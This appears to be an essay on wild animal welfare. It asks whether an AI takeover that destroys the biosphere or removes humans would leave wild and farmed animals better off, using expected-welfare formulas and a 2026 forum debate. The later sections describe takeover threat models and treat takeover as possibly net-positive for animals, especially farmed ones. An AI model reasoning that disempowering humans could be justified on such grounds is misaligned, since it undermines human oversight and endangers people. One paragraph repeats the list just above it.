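Fish are by far the most numerous wild vertebrates, but nobody knows precisely how many there are. *Why Wild Animal Suffering Matters*, a blog post, estimates that one family of fish, the bristlemouths, numbers from hundreds of trillions to hundreds of quadrillions, a thousandfold range. Fishing records give a firmer minimum, since people caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019, according to *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*.

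There are far fewer fish than invertebrates. The figures in the table below are all rough. Those for fish and insects come from *Most animals have bad lives*, those for marine arthropods (such as krill) from Rethink Priorities, and those for soil animals from *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (nematodes are tiny worms).

| Group | Alive at one time | Per human |
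|---|---|---|
| Wild fish | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 100,000 |
| Insects | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 100 million |
| Soil arthropods | 10¹⁹ | 1.2 billion |
| Marine arthropods | 10²⁰ | 12 billion |
| Topsoil nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 54 billion |

Small animals might count for less because they feel less. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022) describes how the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill tries weighting animals by their neurons in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A human has about 80 billion neurons and a beetle 50,000, and wild fish together have 17 times as many as humanity. But fish aren't decisive under this weighting, because smaller animals may have even more neurons in total. If insects average as many neurons as beetles, 100 million insects have about 60 times as many as one human. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and if that is typical, the soil's nematodes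 together have about 200 times as many as humanity.

The total therefore depends heavily on which invertebrates are sentient. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), signed by many scientists and philosophers, says there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Animal Ethics' *Sentience in aquatic animals* calls this "likely", which is stronger than the declaration's wording. Bentham's Bulldog is about 80 per cent confident that fish feel pain and about 60 per cent confident that most arthropods do. If nematodes are also sentient, even a complete account of the lives of fish would not settle whether the total is positive or negative.

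### From habitat loss to agnosticism

Brian Tomasik draws the most drastic practical conclusion, writing in 2016 that because most wild animals have net-negative experiences, habitat loss "should in general be encouraged rather than opposed". *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future*, which quotes him, objects that the same reasoning would favor shrinking a town where war or disease had made life miserable, when people would instead want to relieve the misery. Habitat loss may also fail to reduce suffering. Rethink Priorities notes that fast-breeding species may tolerate it better than others, so damaged land could end up with more of the animals whose young die in vast numbers.

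Bentham's Bulldog also favours smaller wild populations, especially of insects and fish. The blogger thinks suffering most likely outweighs pleasure in wild animals' lives by a sizeable margin, but concedes that the question is still somewhat open.

Horta holds that animals that die soon after birth have little or no happiness. He calls such judgements informed guesses, but thinks knowledge of what happens to the animals supports them well. He concludes that people should help. According to a review of his book *Making a Stand for Animals*, he compares wild animals to people in poor countries, whom the rich should help against disease whether or not the rich caused it. He favours mass vaccination for the animals' own sake; governments already vaccinate foxes against rabies, but to protect humans. He also opposes killing invasive animals, such as ruddy ducks in Europe, because nobody would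 treat humans that way. Citing his pessimism as support for destroying wildlife would therefore misrepresent his view.

MacAskill is much less sure. Fish dominate his neuron-weighted comparison, and he finds it hard to tell whether most of them, especially prey fish, have positive welfare. In the book he calls it "plausible (though uncertain)" that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. Human activity has probably reduced animal numbers over the past forty years, though the evidence is limited and conflicting. If wild animals' lives are worse than nothing, he writes, then from the animals' perspective "the enormous growth and expansion of Homo sapiens has been a good thing", a conclusion he calls dizzying.

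He was just as cautious in July 2022, a few weeks before the book came out, when he spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He said he would be wary of "paving over the jungle" based on such a shaky evaluation. He said he was a little more optimistic than others who had looked into the question, mainly because people know so little about what fish and invertebrates feel. He added that the world looks much better if welfare means getting what you want, since animals generally want to go on living. Bentham's Bulldog rejects that as evidence of a good life, because evolution would make even a miserable animal want to live.

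Wild Animal Initiative takes no position on whether wild animals' lives are net negative overall. Its *Core Concepts* (2023) defines a net-negative life as one "which an individual would rather not have lived" because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. This adds a preference to Ng's sum of feelings, although a fish cannot look back on its life and state such a preference. The organisation considers net-negative lives especially likely in populations where most of the young die soon after birth, but says there is tremendous uncertainty about which animals have them. It asks researchers to find out which species are sentient and from what age, what animals experience at each stage of life, and which measures could help them. It also warns that research may never remove the uncertainty completely. Views published by staff members, including Mal Graham's caution about ants, are their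 own and not the organisation's.

Wild Animal Initiative's research is still at an early stage. Its *Wild fish welfare* (June 2026) presented a first look at injuries and deformities in wild fish, which are easy to see and probably go with lower welfare. It described existing knowledge as very limited, because most research on fish welfare concerns farmed fish. Counting injuries could show which fish are worse off than others, but not whether an uninjured fish has a good life.

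### Acting without knowing the answer

Someone who doesn't know whether wild lives are good can still try to improve them. Rethink Priorities finds that measures which reduce suffering without changing the number or mix of animals are more likely to appeal to people with different attitudes to risk. Such measures are hard to find. A fox saved by a vaccine, for example, may have more cubs, which need food. Wild Animal Initiative suggests that in some populations contraception could reduce the number of young that die without changing the total. *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future* proposes gene editing to make animals suffer less, which the philosopher Kyle Johannsen likens to a permanent painkiller. Such editing would take far more knowledge of side effects than anyone has now.

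The other option is to study first. Rethink Priorities imagines an intervention that will either raise or lower total welfare by 100 units, with a chance of success between 35 and 67 per cent. Averaging the range gives 51 per cent and an expected gain of 2 units, so someone who strictly maximises expected welfare would go ahead. Many people would rather narrow the range first. Johannsen objects that a doctor in an emergency can't wait for perfect knowledge, and that every delay brings more generations of terrible lives. His objection assumes that the lives are terrible, which an agnostic doubts.

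Another objection, which also applies to agnostics, is that people who make decisions about land can't avoid affecting how many animals live on it, because farming, logging and conservation already do. *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* argues that the effects of most interventions come mainly from changes in land use that alter the numbers of soil animals, and that refusing to quantify these effects is refusing to think about trade-offs. At sea, more fishing usually leaves fewer of the species people catch, but *The moral ambiguity of fishing on wild aquatic animal populations* finds the net effect on wild animals' welfare highly ambiguous.

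The objection shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but it gives no reason to prefer one change over another. If nobody knows whether a nematode's life is good, knowing that a pasture holds more nematodes than a wheat field gives no reason to choose either. Even modest measures raise this problem. Bird-safe glass could save more than a billion birds a year from flying into buildings, and many of those birds would go on to eat insects. If insects are sentient, the effect on the insects could easily outweigh the benefit to the birds, and nobody knows whether that effect would be good or bad.

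## Whether AI takeover would leave wild animals better off

Even if wild animals' total welfare is negative, an AI takeover might not help them. It might leave them alive, so their suffering continues, or remove humans who would have learned to relieve it. Premise 3 of the argument rules out the first possibility and premise 4 rules out the second, and both premises are forecasts.

### What a takeover would do to the biosphere

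Besides competing with living things for land, sunlight and matter, an AI could burn them as fuel. According to *but why would the ai kill us*, burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though the author gives this figure from memory. If it is right, ten days of collecting sunlight would yield as much energy as burning the forest, so an AI would want the land even more than the trees. An AI that expanded into space might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth would then receive only the collectors' waste heat, which plants can't use, so the plants would die, along with nearly everything that depends on them.

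In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues against the view that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting sunlight in space would lose very little energy by letting Earth's share through. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. He would have to want to, and an AI would likewise have to care about something on Earth to spare it.

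Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy the sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land it lives on. When cars replaced horses, people sent the horses to glue factories. Wild animals have even less to offer an AI than humans do.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that some AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that companies don't want an AI that stops early. If one escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with a hundred goals would want all the sunlight if more energy always helped even slightly with just one of them. I find this persuasive for AIs that care nothing for life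 on Earth, but it isn't evidence about how likely such AIs are.

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* (plex, 2024, writing under a pseudonym) gives nature less than a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving an AI that kills every human. In the comments, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt puts the chance at around 1 per cent, partly because his understanding of the situation could be wrong. Many people value conservation, and it might be a simple enough goal for a somewhat misaligned AI to pick up. Such an AI might have to kill everyone to seize power, while forests would pose no threat to it.

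Nature is much more likely to survive if some humans do. Cotton-Barratt puts its chance of surviving in the tens of per cent when an AI kills most humans but not all. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks human extinction is unlikely even after a takeover, because the AI might be slightly kind or have reasons to bargain. He says that if humans kept even a tiny share of the resources, they could easily preserve some nature. Premise 3 is therefore much more likely to hold for takeovers that kill everyone than for takeovers in general.

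An AI might also destroy civilisation and then fail to keep its own power stations and chip factories running. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* considers what would follow. Predators would kill most farmed animals, while dogs and horses might come to resemble their wild ancestors. Wild populations might grow, though perhaps not by much, since Brian Tomasik cautiously estimates that humans have reduced them by only 5 or 10 per cent. Another species might develop technology and start farming animals before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

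### Twelve possible cases

A simple model from 2023 shows how premises 3 and 4 interact. It supposes that AI eliminates all humans, ignores everything that happened before then, and asks four yes-or-no questions:

- Would wild animals have good lives, on balance, without humans?
- Would humans, if they survived, make wild animals' lives better than that?
- Would wild animals have good lives, on balance, with humans around?
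- Would the AI kill the animals too?

The answer depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether wild animals' lives would be good without humans, whether they would be good with humans, whether humans would improve them, and whether the AI would kill the animals. Four of the 16 possible sets of answers are contradictory, which leaves 12. For example, if lives are good without humans and humans improve them, they can't be bad with humans. If the AI kills the animals, the result is better for them only if their lives under humans would have been bad. If it spares them, the result is better only if humans would have made their lives worse.

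| Lives without humans | Effect of humans | Lives with humans | If AI kills animals | If AI spares animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Improve | Good | Worse | Worse |
| Good | Worsen | Good | Worse | Better |
| Good | Worsen | Bad | Better | Better |
| Bad | Worsen | Bad | Better | Better |
| Bad | Improve | Bad | Better | Worse |
| Bad | Improve | Good | Worse | Worse |

The takeover is better for wild animals in six cases and worse in six. Because of how the model is built, swapping "good" with "bad" and "improve" with "worsen" reverses the verdict in every case, so the cases must split evenly whatever animals' lives are like. The even split therefore doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance that the takeover would be better for them.

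The cases are not equally likely either. Someone who is confident that an AI would kill the animals and that humans would leave their lives bad should put most of the probability on two cells of the table, both marked "better". The model also doesn't account for how much animals' lives change, so a future in which humans vaccinate some foxes counts as much as one in which they end hunger among wild animals.

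### A worked comparison

Putting numbers on the outcomes brings size and probability back in. Let p be the chance that a takeover ends animal life, w₀ the future welfare of wild animals if they survive without humans, and w₁ their future welfare under human control. If the animals die out, their future welfare is zero, so their expected welfare after a takeover is (1 − p)w₀. The effect of a takeover on wild animals is therefore

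(1 − p)w₀ − w₁.

As an illustration, suppose p is 0.5 and w₀ is −100. If humans would improve wild lives slightly, so that w₁ is −80, the effect is −50 + 80 = +30, and the takeover is better for wild animals. If humans would make wild lives good enough for w₁ to be +20, the effect is −50 − 20 = −70, and the takeover is worse. The results differ even though wild lives could be equally bad today in both examples.

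A takeover can also leave wild animals worse off when their welfare is negative in every future. If w₁ is −80 but p is only 0.1, the effect is −90 + 80 = −10, because the AI probably leaves the animals alive and removes humans, who were helping them a little.

Tomasik's estimate gives a useful benchmark. Suppose humans go on reducing wild populations by 10 per cent and change nothing else, so that w₁ is 0.9 times w₀. If w₀ is −100, the takeover is better for wild animals whenever p is above 10 per cent. If w₀ is +100, it is better only when p is below 10 per cent. So if humans carried on as they do now, negative welfare and a modest chance of biosphere destruction would be enough for the argument. (That would still not justify causing a takeover.)

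The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an AI which spares animals otherwise leaves them alone. A September 2025 list of ten ways AI could go badly for animals includes a takeover by an AI that sees animals as tools or ornaments and keeps them suffering. The first item on the list is the destruction of the biosphere. One reader objected that this might be better than the present. One of the list's writers was sympathetic, but wanted the list to make sense to people who think the extinction of wild animals would be very bad.

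### What humans would do with wild animals

In the best case for human control, people use advanced AI to relieve suffering in the wild. AI could help them predict how a vaccine or a contraceptive would affect the rest of an ecosystem, which nobody can do well now. But these predictions require good data, and AI will probably speed up modelling sooner than fieldwork. Somebody still has to catch animals, take blood samples and find out which measurements reflect welfare.

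People would also have to want to do this. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, reported in March 2026 that people in surveys express some concern for wild animals and support certain narrow ways of helping them, but he doubts they would support large-scale interventions. He also cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare to the document that sets out the values of its model, Claude.

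The most likely alternative may be that people preserve nature as it is. In an 80,000 Hours article, the author worries more about wild-animal suffering persisting after advanced AI arrives than about factory farming persisting. Cheap meat substitutes could make factory farms pointless, but they wouldn't change the lives of wild animals such as herring. If an AI then locked in present values, making them very hard to change, people might never come to see hunger and parasites in the wild as problems to solve.

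Humans could also change the number of wild animals without intending to. Cities, mines and data centres might continue to shrink habitats, which would bring w₁ closer to zero whether it is positive or negative. Climate change could instead increase the number of animals on land. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that warming would open vast cold regions to animals, and that the species quickest to colonise them would be those whose young die in the greatest numbers. They expect fewer animals in warmer oceans, but think the increase on land may outweigh that decline.

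Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future should be a priority, and Horta and Rozas want longtermists to consider every sentient being in that future. They worry most that humans will take wild animals, or microbes from which animals could evolve, to other planets. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, which are tiny and very hardy animals, crashed on the Moon. The tardigrades could not have thrived there, but scientists have discussed terraforming Mars (making it more like Earth) and deliberately sending living material to other planets. Ordinary probes also carry microbes, because nobody can sterilise a spacecraft completely. Horta and Rozas expect the same high death rates among the young wherever life evolves under natural selection with limited resources.

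Eckerström Liedholm points out that humans could at most reduce the number of wild animals on Earth to zero, but could start new populations on an enormous number of other planets. This asymmetry matters especially to people with suffering-focused ethics.

### The March 2026 debate

From 23 to 29 March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, debated a closely related question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2026), the organiser's announcement, gave the statement as "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", with "probably" meaning a 70 per cent likelihood. *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), the discussion thread, left out "probably" and let voters decide what "goes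 well" meant.

Among voters who disagreed, the most common argument was that industrialisation made humans richer but also led to factory farms, so there was no reason to expect the next major technology to be better for animals. Others feared that present values would be locked in or that wild animals would spread to other planets.

On the other side, Erich Grunewald argued that people's values towards animals have improved, but that cheaper meat production has so far outweighed the improvement. He expected meat to stop getting cheaper and tastier before its substitutes do, after which better values would prevail. He also hoped that a superintelligent AI could advise people on helping wild animals. A voter called OscarD argued that when intelligence is almost free, outcomes depend mainly on what people ultimately value, and that more people value animals' welfare than value their suffering.

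Tremlett posted the final result as a chart. Steven Rouk, a participant, read it as showing a slight majority for "disagree", with votes clustered at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" but few at "mostly agree".

Eckerström Liedholm put the chance that AGI goes well for animals, if it goes well for humans, at about 30 per cent. He set a demanding standard, requiring the ratio of positive to negative experiences to rise meaningfully from today's level and exceed 1. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) put the chance that aligned superintelligence is good for animals at 70 per cent. He gave a 30 per cent chance to futures in which researchers have time to solve alignment properly, and an 80 per cent chance of a good result for animals in those futures. He gave a 15 per cent chance to futures in which today's techniques turn out to work, and a 50 per cent chance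 of a good result in those. The weighted average is (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.70.

Neither figure is enough to tell whether a takeover would leave wild animals better off, because that also depends on p and w₀. Suppose again that p is 0.5 and w₀ is −100, and that w₁ is +20 if things go well for wild animals and −80 if they don't. If the chance that things go well is 70 per cent, the expected w₁ is −10 and a takeover is worse by 40. If it is 30 per cent, the expected w₁ is −50 and a takeover makes no difference.

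A small chance of spreading animals to other planets could matter more than all of this. In the debate's live discussion (Tremlett 2026, *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*), a participant called Jo_ gave a rogue AI at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so, and thought a human-friendly AI at least ten times as likely to terraform planets. If the chances are 0.1 and 1 per cent, and the new animals would live on a hundred planets, each with a welfare of −100, this lowers expected welfare by about 10 after a takeover and by about 100 under human control. Using Dickens's 70 per cent, a takeover is then better by about 50, instead of worse by 40.

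I made up the figure of a hundred planets, and Jo_ was tentative about the probabilities and did not want anyone to act on them. Tremlett suggested that the comparison might even be reversed, since terraforming needs very capable AI, which is the hardest to align. Lee Wall, another participant, found it hard to see why a human-aligned AI would stock planets with wildlife unless people had taught it to value wild nature for its own sake. It is also uncertain whether w₁ would be positive or negative on each new planet. If wild lives there were good, the same calculation would count heavily against a takeover.

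### Farmed animals and digital minds

The formula covers only wild animals. Including farmed animals almost certainly strengthens the case for takeover. Humans now kill more than 80 billion land vertebrates a year for food and other products, according to Horta and Rozas, and many of these animals suffer for most of their lives. An AI that killed or disempowered humans would probably end farming at once. If the future welfare of farmed animals under human control were −30, a takeover that left wild animals worse off by 70 would leave animals overall worse off by 40.

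Many voters in the debate hoped that AI would make cultivated meat cheap, which would shrink that −30. Jim Buhler objected that this can't count as an advantage of human control over a takeover, because humans would at best end farming eventually, and a takeover would probably end it sooner. The size of the loss in the meantime is very uncertain. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities argued that cultivated meat has to overcome regulatory, political and consumer barriers in turn. AI could also make farms worse by detecting disease early enough for farmers to pack animals in more tightly. Horta and Rozas worry that humans will design new animals, some in chronic pain and others so unfamiliar that nobody notices their suffering.

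It is also uncertain whether farming would spread into space. Aidan Kankyoku thought humans were more likely to take factory farms to other planets than to take nature there. Tristan Katz doubted that people capable of such journeys would still rely on such an inefficient way to produce food.

Digital minds, sentient beings that exist in computers, could matter more than either group. Eckerström Liedholm notes that almost all future experiences might belong to simulated minds unlike any human or animal. He counts simulated animals as animals, so in his view they bear directly on whether the future goes well for animals. One voter feared that a human-aligned AI would repeatedly simulate Earth's evolution for science or entertainment, and that the simulated animals would feel pain.

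A misaligned AI could also create more sentient beings than it destroyed, as Knutsson warned. Dickens mentions the possibility of a malevolent or vindictive AI filling the universe with animal-like beings that do nothing but suffer. The comparison then depends on which minds the AI would create and which ones humans would create instead.
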